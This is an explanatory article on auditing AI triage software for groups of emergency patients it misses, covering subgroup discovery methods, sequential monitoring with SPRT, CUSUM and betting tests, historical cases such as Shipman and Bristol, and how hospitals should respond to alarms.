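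American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if they can review the basis of the advice for themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A triage nurse with a full waiting room may not be able to review the basis of a risk score. The exemption concerns what makers may sell and does not require hospitals to compare miss rates between groups.

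Many hospitals have not made such comparisons voluntarily. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models said they had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. The survey covered all kinds of models and relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show how many hospitals had checked a triage system for missed patients. Alamoudi and colleagues found that few studies of AI triage report regular checks by patient group after launch.

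Someone also has to decide in advance which results will lead to action. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating when sensitivity falls below 80% in any group or differs by more than five percentage points between two groups. In their hypothetical example, sensitivity is 90% for white patients from the least deprived areas and 69% for minority patients from the most deprived ones. Overall sensitivity, calculated from their counts, is 83%, so an audit that checked only the overall figure against the 80% threshold would not have led to an investigation.

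The five-point rule would also raise many false alarms. If four groups each had 100 urgent patients and the system's true sensitivity was 85% for all of them, the best and worst results would usually differ by more than five points by chance alone. Staff who investigate repeated false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, so a hospital needs to set the limit based on the number of urgent patients in each group.

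## How can a missed group be found that nobody thought to check?

Auditors can compare miss rates only between groups that someone has named, and most audits name age, sex and race. But a system may miss patients because of a complaint, a drug, the way they arrived or a combination of these. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 urgent patients in a year, and 40 of them have an infection and take a beta blocker, which hides their racing pulse. The system misses 24 of the 40 (60%) and 15% of everyone else. The miss rate is then 24% among all 200 urgent patients on beta blockers, 19.5% among all 400 with an infection, and about 17% for both men and women. Auditors would have to check the combination to find the 60% miss rate.

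Atypical presentation is even harder to check because the record has no field for it. A triage form holds a complaint, vital signs and a short note. A nurse can't record "heart attack without chest pain" at triage because nobody has diagnosed the heart attack yet.

### Searching for the largest errors

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, built a search method called AFISP. It works in five steps:

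1. The auditors list characteristics that might define a group, including ones the audited model doesn't use.
2. A second model learns to predict, from those characteristics, how large the audited model's error will be for each patient.
3. The software selects the patients with the largest expected errors, and shrinks this set until the audited model performs worse in it than a minimum the auditors have chosen.
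4. A third model looks for short rules that distinguish these patients from the rest, such as "has anaemia and lung disease".
5. A statistical test checks whether performance is below the minimum among all patients who fit each rule.

The researchers tried AFISP on a model that predicts deterioration in hospital inpatients. They used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, including age, sex, route of admission and more than 80 illnesses. The search found 13 groups, and the table shows some of them.

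| Group | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60,998 | 0.986 |
| Anaemia and non-specific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

None of the 13 rules uses age or sex, and nine combine two characteristics. An exhaustive search of all 34,716 groups that one or two characteristics could define flagged 748, including all 13. Many of these groups contained nearly the same patients under different descriptions. In simulated data with one planted bad group, the exhaustive search found it in 95% of trials and AFISP found it in 83%. However, the exhaustive search becomes very slow as the number of characteristics grows.

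Since a low AUROC within a group doesn't necessarily mean a high miss rate, a triage audit should search for misses directly. It would keep only the patients who proved to be urgent, mark each as caught or missed, and train the second model to predict which were missed.

The second model should also be of a different type from the first. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) looks for hidden errors in a similar way. It found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, were poor at detecting the errors left by a risk model that also used trees.

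A newer method, described by Neher and Wolfson (2026) in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, grows a single tree of groups. It takes each characteristic in turn and compares two running totals. For age, these are the share of actual deaths that occurred in patients up to a given age and the share of predicted deaths that the model assigned to them. If patients up to 50 account for 15% of actual deaths but only 10% of predicted ones, the gap is five percentage points. The software finds the largest gap at any age, then shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap and repeats the search within each part.

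In simulated data with no bad groups, the method falsely reported a bad group in 4.8% of trials, close to the intended 5%. With 1,000 records, it detected the strongest planted error 94% of the time. These simulations tested errors in predicted risk. The method can also search for differences in sensitivity, which a triage audit needs, but Neher and Wolfson have not yet measured how often it raises false alarms when used this way.

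They also applied it to six models that predicted death in 30,510 heart attack patients from an old drug trial. The models had similar overall accuracy, but most of the groups with inaccurate predictions took three or more characteristics to describe, so a search limited to pairs of characteristics would not have described them fully.

### Clustering the notes

AFISP and the tree can only use characteristics recorded as separate fields, but clustering can use the free text of the triage note. A language model turns each note into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for notes with similar meanings. Other software sorts the notes into perhaps 50 clusters without using the patients' outcomes. The hospital then counts the missed urgent patients in each cluster, and a clinician reads notes from the worst cluster to see what the patients share. Notes such as "tired, off her food, not herself"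 might end up together even if the nurses chose different complaints from the list.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on chest X-rays, not triage notes. They sorted 22,281 images into 15 clusters and measured how well a model recognised an enlarged heart in each. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across recorded groups such as age, sex and race.

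That comparison exaggerates the advantage of clustering, because the software grouped the images partly by the model's output. A cluster of images to which the model gave low scores will have low sensitivity almost by definition. A triage audit can avoid this circularity by clustering the notes alone.

Some clusters had a recognisable cause. The researchers looked through one of the worst and noticed that many of the images showed pacemakers. When they retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Other clusters matched nothing in the records. The clusters also depended on the software that turned images into numbers. A version trained on medical images produced a cluster of older patients with a sensitivity of 17%, which the general-purpose version did not produce. A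 hospital should therefore cluster its notes in more than one way.

### Multicalibration

A model is multicalibrated if its predicted risks are right in every group that a given class of rules can describe. The class might contain every combination of up to three recorded characteristics. For every group S in the class and every predicted risk v, the model must satisfy

|average of (Y − v) among patients in S with predicted risk v| ≤ α,

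where Y is 1 for an urgent patient and 0 for any other, and α is the permitted error, for example two percentage points. In practice the requirement leaves out very small groups, whose averages are mostly noise.

Suppose 1,000 patients each get a predicted risk of 5%, and 50 of them are urgent. The model is calibrated across all 1,000 patients, but it underestimates the risk for 100 who have an infection and take a beta blocker. Of these, 23 are urgent, compared with 27 of the other 900. The usual algorithm searches for any group and risk level where the error is larger than a tolerance, α. When it finds this group, it raises the prediction for the 100 patients by 18 points to 23% and lowers it for the rest to 3%. It then repeats the search until it finds no more such errors. If the threshold for an urgent rank is 10%, all 100 patients are now ranked as urgent.

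The process always ends. Correcting an average error of d in a share g of all patients lowers the model's mean squared error by g × d². This error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(g × α²) corrections if each one exceeds α and affects at least a share g of all patients.

The guarantee covers only groups in the class. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) points out that the approach assumes recorded features can approximate any hidden disadvantaged group. If records don't list drugs, no rule can identify patients on beta blockers. Multicalibration also can't supply missing information, so it wouldn't help heart attack patients whose records show only nausea and tiredness.

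### The Bergen study

*Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients*, published on 31 December 2024, searched for groups that nurses had undertriaged at two Norwegian hospitals, using 205,488 records from Bergen and 304,997 from Trondheim. The researchers trained models on severely ill patients to predict which of them nurses had assigned to the third triage level or a less urgent one, then measured how much each patient characteristic contributed to the prediction.

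The department responsible for the patient was the most important factor in undertriage at both hospitals. Undertriage was more likely for orthopaedic and plastic surgery patients in Bergen, and for orthopaedic patients and late-night arrivals in Trondheim. The Trondheim model had an AUROC of only about 0.6, so the evidence for the Trondheim groups is weak. Nurses undertriaged 1,579 patients in Bergen (0.8% of all patients) and 736 in Trondheim (0.2%), but the paper gives no miss rates for the groups it found.

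An earlier study of the Bergen department, *Validation of a modified South African triage scale in a high-resource setting* (Markussen, Brevik and colleagues, 2023), used conventional methods to examine 162,034 visits. The table shows miss rates calculated from its sensitivities.

| Severely ill patients | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 14.3% |
| Medical | 8.7% |
| Surgical | 22.9% |
| Under 18 | 30.4% |
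| 18 to 65 | 14.2% |
| Over 65 | 12.0% |

Nurses missed surgical patients 2.6 times as often as medical ones, although the AUROC was almost the same for both (0.872 and 0.877). Comparing these two obvious categories had already revealed the main problem, and machine learning narrowed it to particular surgical departments. Part of the gap may arise because both studies counted direct transfer to surgery as severe illness. This may also explain the high miss rate in children, because the department treats few children with medical illnesses.

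Both studies define overtriage as ranking a patient at one of the top two levels and then sending them home, but their counts differ widely. The machine-learning study counted seven such patients in Bergen, while Markussen and colleagues counted 1,754 over a largely overlapping period. At least one of the datasets must contain an error, and the later paper labels its triage levels inconsistently. The undertriage rates are closer, at 7.7 and about 6.6 per 1,000 patients. The machine-learning study had no data on symptoms or vital signs, so it could not have found an atypical presentation.

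### Groups that look bad by chance

A search that tests many groups will flag some by chance. If auditors test 200 groups for a high miss rate at the 5% level, and the system treats all of them equally well, about ten will still be flagged. Auditors can address this by finding suspect groups in one half of the data and testing them in the other. The table assumes that ten of the 200 groups truly have a high miss rate, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting such a group.

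| | Groups with a high miss rate | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in the first half | 10 | 190 |
| Flagged in the first half | 8 | 9.5 |
| Flagged again in the second half | 6.4 | 0.5 |

More than half of the groups flagged by the first search are false alarms, compared with about one in 14 of those still flagged after the second test. The second test is independent of the first only if all visits by the same patient go into the same half of the data.

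Dividing the data leaves only half the patients for each test. Suppose the system misses 12 of 30 urgent patients in a group, when its usual miss rate is 20%. Chance would produce a result at least this bad about 1% of the time. With 6 misses among 15 patients, the miss rate is the same, but chance would produce such a result 6% of the time, so the test would not flag the group. A hospital can avoid dividing its data by searching last year's records and testing the groups it finds on next year's patients, though it then has to wait.

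Auditors can instead keep the data together and demand stronger evidence. The Holm–Bonferroni method compares the smallest of 200 p-values with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199, and so on. This works if the auditors chose the 200 groups before looking at the results. Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to rules that AFISP had derived from the same patients, so the correction doesn't account for the search. They report p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, yet the 95% interval for one group's AUROC runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the minimum of 0.944. The groups with the lowest AUROCs would probably also fall below the minimum in new patients, but the borderline ones might not.

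### Records without race, language or disability

No search can find a group by a characteristic that the hospital never recorded. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices authorised by the FDA came with information on race or ethnicity. Auditors sometimes estimate membership instead, for example by guessing ethnicity from surnames and addresses. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets missed, they shrink the gap:

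measured gap = true gap × (a − b),

where a is the share of people labelled as members who really are members, and b is the share of members among everyone else. With true miss rates of 40% and 20%, a = 70% and b = 5%, the audit would find rates of 34% and 21%. A gap of 20 percentage points would look like one of 13.

Errors in guessing who belongs to a group are often related to who gets missed, which can hide a gap. Suppose 100 urgent patients need an interpreter. Staff book one for 50 of them, and the system misses 20% of these and 40% of the other 50. An audit that identifies the group by interpreter bookings will report 20%, the same as for everyone else, because it leaves out the 50 patients without a booking. Guessing group membership from addresses can exaggerate a gap if people in the same area have other disadvantages. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti,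 Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of estimated membership to multicalibration, where the same problem of missing data arises.

Recording more details about patients would solve this, but patients may reasonably object. A list of disabilities or ethnic origins can do harm if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose, and several details together may identify a person. A hospital can reduce the risk by asking only a random sample of patients for these details, with their consent, and storing the answers apart from the clinical record. The sample would also provide a and b for the formula. Recording interpreter needs for everyone is easier to justify, because staff need that information to treat the patient.

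A search that looks only for bad figures can go wrong even when the group data are complete. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of opioid use after surgery that seemed to perform much better in Black patients than in white patients. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, and the difference shrank once the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics. Auditors should therefore also question results that look surprisingly good in a small group.

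### A group too small to prove

Suppose a search finds that the system gave low priority to four of the six urgent patients who used insulin and reported nausea. If the system usually misses 20% of urgent patients, four or more misses in a group of six would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time. Among 200 groups of this size, about three would look at least this bad by chance, so the result is weaker evidence than if only one group had been checked.

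One response is to pull a small group's estimated miss rate towards the hospital's average. If the system missed 4 of 6 patients in a group, adding 20 imaginary patients with the usual miss rate of 20% gives 8 misses among 26, or 31% instead of 67%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses regression to estimate performance in overlapping groups. Such estimates are steadier, but they can hide a small group that the system really does miss.

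The hospital should first have clinicians read the four charts. Diabetes can dull the pain of a heart attack, so the four cases could plausibly share a cause. The charts may also show whether the nurse had any warning. The auditors should then write down the exact definition of the group and test it only on new patients. Other hospitals that use the same software could test the same definition. Ten hospitals of similar size would together have about 60 such urgent patients a year.

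Meanwhile, the hospital can take precautions that would do little harm if the finding is wrong. Bissoto and colleagues recommend specialist review and separate monitoring for groups with poor results, even when the cause is unknown. If 150 patients a year fit the description and are ranked low, reassessing each for five minutes would take 12.5 hours of nursing time a year. Retraining the model or moving the whole group up the queue needs stronger evidence, because other urgent patients would wait longer. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) likewise treats such findings as a guide to where to investigate, not as proof that a model is biased or unsafe. The hospital should also set a date for reviewing the precaution, so that it doesn't lapse unnoticed or become permanent without evidence.

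## How many patients are missed before the figures prove it?

A hospital can prove that a system misses critically ill patients in one group too often only after the system has missed some of them. Suppose a department has 60,000 visits a year, 10% of them from one group, and 2% of that group's visits are by critically ill patients. That makes 120 such patients a year, or 10 a month. The hospital accepts a miss rate of 15%, perhaps because its nurses achieved that before the software arrived. If the group's true miss rate is 25%, the system misses about one more patient a month than the hospital accepts.

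### Waiting for a fixed number of patients

The simplest test waits for a set number of critically ill patients and then counts the misses. Suppose the hospital allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 15%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 25%. The number of patients it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.15 × 0.85) + 0.842 × √(0.25 × 0.75))/(0.25 − 0.15))² ≈ 91,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The hospital raises the alarm if the system has missed 20 or more of the 91.

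Reaching 91 patients takes nine months. By then the system has missed about 23 of them, 9 more than it would have missed at the accepted rate. The table gives the same calculation for other true miss rates. The last row uses exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable for so few patients.

| True miss rate | Critically ill patients needed | Time | Missed by then | In excess of the accepted rate |
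|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 342 | 34 months | 68 | 17 |
| 25% | 91 | 9 months | 23 | 9 |
| 40% | 18 | 2 months | 7 | 4 or 5 |

A small gap therefore results in more missed patients than a large one before anyone can prove it exists. Proving a gap also takes longer when the group is small. If the group made up 1% of visits instead of 10%, the 91 patients would take more than seven years to arrive.

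### Checking after every patient

Staff who see the misses adding up won't want to wait nine months. But if they repeat the 5% test every month, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that repeating an ordinary test for long enough is certain to produce one. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of software that grades language models, an uncorrected rolling test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

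The sequential probability ratio test can be updated after every patient. It compares how probable each result is under miss rates of 25% and 15%. A miss is 0.25/0.15 = 1.67 times as probable at the higher rate, and a catch is 0.75/0.85 = 0.88 times as probable. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios, so each miss adds 0.511 to the score and each catch subtracts 0.125. It raises an alarm if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and clears the system if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

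Six misses in a row would raise the alarm at once. At the 56th patient, an alarm would require at least 16 misses in total. When the gap is real, the score rises by an average of 0.034 per patient, and the test ends after about 56 patients on average, which takes less than six months. By then, 14 patients have been missed, about 6 of them in excess. The average includes the one run in five that wrongly clears the system. Some runs take longer than the fixed test would.

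### CUSUM charts

A hospital has to keep monitoring the system after a test has cleared it, because an update or a change in the hospital's patients could make the system perform worse. Continuing the same score would be a slow way to detect this. After 300 patients at a miss rate of 15%, the score would be around −9, and if the miss rate then rose to 25%, the score would take nearly three years to reach the alarm level.

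A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this patient's points).

*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, explains that the chart can then detect a deterioration quickly even after a run of good results. With the same points and an alarm level of 2.77, the chart detects the gap in the example after about 62 patients, by which time the system has made about 6 excess misses.

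The drawback is that the chart has no end point, so it will eventually give a false alarm. In the example, this would happen about once every 570 patients, or about every five years. A hospital that monitored 20 groups of this size would get a false alarm about every three months.

The points can also allow for differences between patients. If p is a patient's expected chance of being missed and R is the increase in the odds that the hospital wants to detect, a miss adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and a catch adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)), a negative number. With p = 0.15 and R = 1.89, these are the 0.511 and −0.125 used above. This adjustment is useful when hospitals treat different kinds of patients, but it can hide the fault the chart is meant to find. If the hospital expects the system to miss 40% of heart attacks without chest pain, a 40% miss rate in those patients will count as normal.

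### Betting against the system

Newer tests remain valid however often auditors look and whenever they stop. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. The gambler must place each bet before seeing the next result, at odds that would not increase the stake on average if the system were fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such bets, states that if the system is fair, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Auditors who raise the alarm at 20 therefore keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the audit runs.

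In the triage example, one such bet multiplies the stake by 1.67 after a miss and by 0.88 after a catch. At a true miss rate of 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.67 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1, so the bet is fair. These multipliers are the ratios from the sequential probability ratio test. To make that test valid indefinitely, the hospital removes the lower limit and raises the alarm level from 2.77 to ln 20, or 3.00. The test then takes about 90 patients on average to detect the gap, about as many as the fixed test, although half of the alarms come within roughly 70. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, likewise describes some loss of power as a general consequence of unlimited checking.

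Chugg and colleagues' own version compares two groups directly, so it doesn't need an accepted miss rate. After each pair of results, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (result in the first group − result in the second),

where a miss counts as 1, a catch counts as 0, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. With miss rates of 25% and 15%, even the best fixed λ would need about 190 pairs, or 19 months. Comparing each patient in the group with the average of several others would shorten this. The method can also ignore gaps below a chosen size, such as five percentage points.

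The researchers tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance data. It kept false alarms within its set limit, whereas repeated tests without correction sometimes had false-alarm rates above 50%. It also usually detected unfairness sooner than repeated tests with a correction. Zhou and colleagues extended the method to auditors who choose which group to examine as they go along, and in their experiments it sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Being able to choose groups during the audit would suit a hospital that suspects a group is being missed but can't yet define it. However, a weak auditor's failure to find a problem doesn't show that the system is safe.

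A betting test that repeats the same bet loses most of its stake during a long period of good performance. A hospital could therefore reasonably use a betting test in the months after launch, when it wants a firm limit on false alarms, and a CUSUM chart in later years.

### Bristol and Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examines how early these methods could have raised an alarm in two British scandals: heart operations on babies under one year old at Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, and deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 people.

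The test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, but the operations in the dataset continued until 1995. The register provided a benchmark for the hospital's death rate. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison. The test found nothing unusual in a team of heart surgeons in London.

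People usually quote the earlier Shipman date. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) says he was "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. He killed the 65th of his 215 confirmed victims in January 1986, so 151 of them died after 1985. But nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, used data from 1993 onwards and put the alarm for Shipman only about 18 months before people raised concerns.

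The false alarms are as relevant to triage as the dates. When researchers drew CUSUM charts for 1,009 family doctors, 12 crossed the alarm level between 1993 and 1999. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At that rate of false alarms, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have put nearly 300 innocent doctors under suspicion. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, then investigating cautiously in several stages.

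### Getting more evidence sooner

Pooling data from several hospitals shortens the wait most, if they share the same fault. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would together see 91 critically ill members of the group in about four weeks. The system would miss about 23 of them across all ten hospitals before the test could prove the problem, compared with about 230 if each hospital tested alone.

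Pooling can also hide a local failure. If the miss rate is 25% at one hospital and 15% at the other nine, the pooled rate is only 16%. Detecting that one-point difference takes about 8,000 patients, or nearly seven years, while the affected hospital could detect its own higher rate in nine months. Hospitals can keep both a pooled chart and their own, but each additional chart adds false alarms.

**Earlier signals** can come from events that are more common than critical illness and appear within hours, such as a nurse overriding a low rank or worse vital signs on a second check. Suppose the system ranks 5,000 of the group's visits low each year, and nurses normally move 5% of those patients up. If the share rose to 8%, a test of the same strength would detect the change after about 380 visits, or less than a month. By then the system would have missed only one extra patient.

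These signals depend on staff noticing something wrong. If nurses also find the group's symptoms unremarkable, they won't override the ranks or repeat the measurements, and the chart won't raise an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence of safety. Overrides can also rise because nurses have lost confidence in the software in general, but an alarm is still a reason to look sooner.

**Past records** let a hospital test the software before it affects anyone. Three years of the example hospital's records would contain 360 critically ill members of the group, enough to detect a miss rate of 25% almost with certainty and one of 20% about four times in five. The records must not include patients the developers used for training. Even then, the selective labels problem remains, and the test can't measure how nurses will respond to the software's advice.

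**A gradual start** does not reduce the number of patients missed before the test is complete. If the hospital uses the software for a quarter of its patients, the test still needs 91 critically ill group members, who now take three years to arrive, and the system still misses 23 patients in that time. A gradual start does expose fewer patients during delays unrelated to the statistics, such as the time it takes for outcomes to reach the records. If the hospital chooses at random who gets the software, it also has a comparison group for checking whether the software caused the problem. But comparing two such groups of equal size requires about 197 critically ill patients in each, which takes more than three years in all.

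### Delays that no test can shorten

All these calculations assume that the hospital knows each patient's outcome at once. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Imperial College London that has used routine records to monitor deaths in English hospitals since 2007. A median of 15 weeks passed between a hospital crossing the alarm level and the system's team sending it a letter. Investigations that involved reading patients' notes then took a median of one year.

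In the triage example, another 35 critically ill patients arrive over 15 weeks and there are three or four more excess misses, which cancels out the misses avoided by using the sequential test. If the software stayed unchanged during a year-long investigation, there would be 12 more excess misses, compared with the 9 that occur before the fixed test raises the alarm. Getting records sooner and responding faster may therefore save more patients than improving the test.

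Diagnoses missing from the records can prevent an alarm altogether. Suppose the system catches 75 of 100 critically ill patients, and the records identify all of those 75 but only half of the 25 it missed. The audit would count 12 or 13 misses, an apparent miss rate of about 14% instead of 25%. If the hospital had set its accepted rate of 15% using more complete data, it would conclude that the system was working well.

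Treatment creates another problem, because staff who act on a high risk score may prevent the event it predicted. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can ignore the effect of treatment in some circumstances, for example if the distortion it causes stays constant over time. A CUSUM chart could then still detect a change in the system, although its measure of the miss rate might be wrong.

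### From missed patients to deaths

In the earlier queue example, a low rank lengthened an urgent patient's wait from 14 to 143 minutes. At 129 extra minutes each, the nine excess misses add about 19 hours of waiting. Real delays may be much shorter, because nurses reassess patients and some tests happen regardless of rank. Among the Kaiser patients with a torn aorta, undertriage was associated with only a 33-minute delay in ordering drugs.

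The evidence on how many deaths such delays cause conflicts:

- In septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by infection), survival fell by about 7.6% for each hour before effective antibiotics, according to a study cited by Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*.
- Among 6,170 patients with a broken hip, taking more than four hours to reach a specialist ward was linked to a 44% increase in deaths within 30 days, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors (*Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*).
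- *Delayed intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found higher mortality among patients who waited more than four hours for intensive care, even after matching them with similar patients.
- *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found higher mortality among those who waited less than four hours, and no clear difference after adjustment.
- In *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, the delay before a doctor's first assessment did not predict death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.04).

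Staff usually treat the sickest patients first, which makes short waits look dangerous. Adjustment removes only the part of this effect that the records capture. In these studies, staff mostly knew the patients were ill and had often begun to treat them. A patient whom triage has missed may get no treatment while waiting, so the same delay could do more harm.

The nine excess misses would plausibly cause roughly zero to two extra deaths, given these figures and the delay of 129 minutes. If delay has no effect, there are no extra deaths. If 10% of the nine patients would have died even without the delay, and delay raises that risk by 44%, there are about 0.4 extra deaths (9 × 0.10 × 0.44). If all nine had septic shock, an unusually time-critical disease, and survival fell by 7.6 percentage points an hour, there are about 1.5.

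The hospital could not detect this harm by counting deaths. If 10% of the group's 120 critically ill patients die each year, the expected number of deaths is 12, but chance alone often moves the actual number by three or four. The hospital therefore can't give proof of extra deaths to someone who requires it before acting.

### Who sets the alarm level

A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but allows more excess misses before the undertriage is detected. The table shows the averages for a CUSUM chart in the example.

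| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 25% miss rate | Excess misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 21 months | 4 months | 4 |
| 2.77 | Nearly 5 years | 6 months | 6 |
| 4.00 | 18 years | 10 months | 10 |

Statisticians can calculate such a table, but choosing a row means weighing harm to patients against staff time. The hospital's senior doctors and nurses should choose it before launch, together with patients from the groups concerned, and the board should approve the choice. The software's maker shouldn't choose, because it could lose a customer if the alarm goes off. The hospital also shouldn't copy an alarm level from elsewhere. Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on simulated patients and found that an alarm level tuned to one set of patients did not work reliably for another.

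NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced a CUSUM system for monitoring stillbirths and newborn deaths. According to the announcement, the system would have given signals at four hospital organisations that later had serious incidents, including East Kent and Nottingham. It doesn't state how many other units would have triggered signals, so the false-alarm rate in that test is unknown.

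The system compares each unit with the national rate and looks for a doubling. According to NHS England's *Annex 4*, a unit with a normal rate crosses the amber level once in 20 periods on average, and the red level once in 100. If a period is a month, as the charts suggest, 100 normal units would together produce about five false amber signals a month. NHS England says an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase is real, but this misinterprets the threshold, because the share of signals that are real depends on how many units have deteriorated.

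The Imperial College system uses a much stricter alert threshold, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per chart in a year. But it monitors 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital organisations, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. That makes almost 16,500 charts, so chance alone would produce about 16 of the roughly 90 alerts a year.

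### What should follow an alarm

Hospitals found something to improve in 69% of the Imperial alerts that the regulator pursued, and in 25% they thought that poor care might have affected outcomes. The 69% probably overstates how many alerts were justified, since reading two dozen sets of notes from any ward might reveal something to improve. Half of the investigations found errors in how the hospital had coded its patients. The regulator was less likely to pursue an alert if the same hospital had already had one for the same condition within a year (44% against 79%). Repeated alerts revealed problems with care less often than single ones (52% against 75%), but still often enough to be worth pursuing.

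NHS England's maternity rules are much faster. Unit leaders must complete a safety check within eight working days, and a senior executive must approve it. After a red signal, someone from outside the organisation must also review the check. A triage department could adapt these rules as follows:

1. **On the same day**, have a nurse reassess every member of the group whom the system ranks low. In the example this means about 14 patients a day, or 70 minutes of work at five minutes each.
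2. **Within two days**, check the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* advises doing this before anything else, because a coding change can look like a decline in care. Precautions for patients should not wait for it.
3. **Within eight working days**, have clinicians from another hospital read the charts of the missed patients, mixed with charts of patients the system caught. They should look for what the missed patients had in common and whether the triage note contained a warning.
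4. **Immediately afterwards**, have a named executive decide whether to keep the system, change its threshold or switch it off for the group, and tell the maker and other hospitals that use it.

The review should consider causes such as sicker patients than before, a real deterioration and chance, all of which NHS Blood and Transplant lists for its own charts of transplant results. If the review finds no cause, the hospital should restart the chart at zero but keep the extra reassessments for about six months, the average time the chart needs to detect the gap again.
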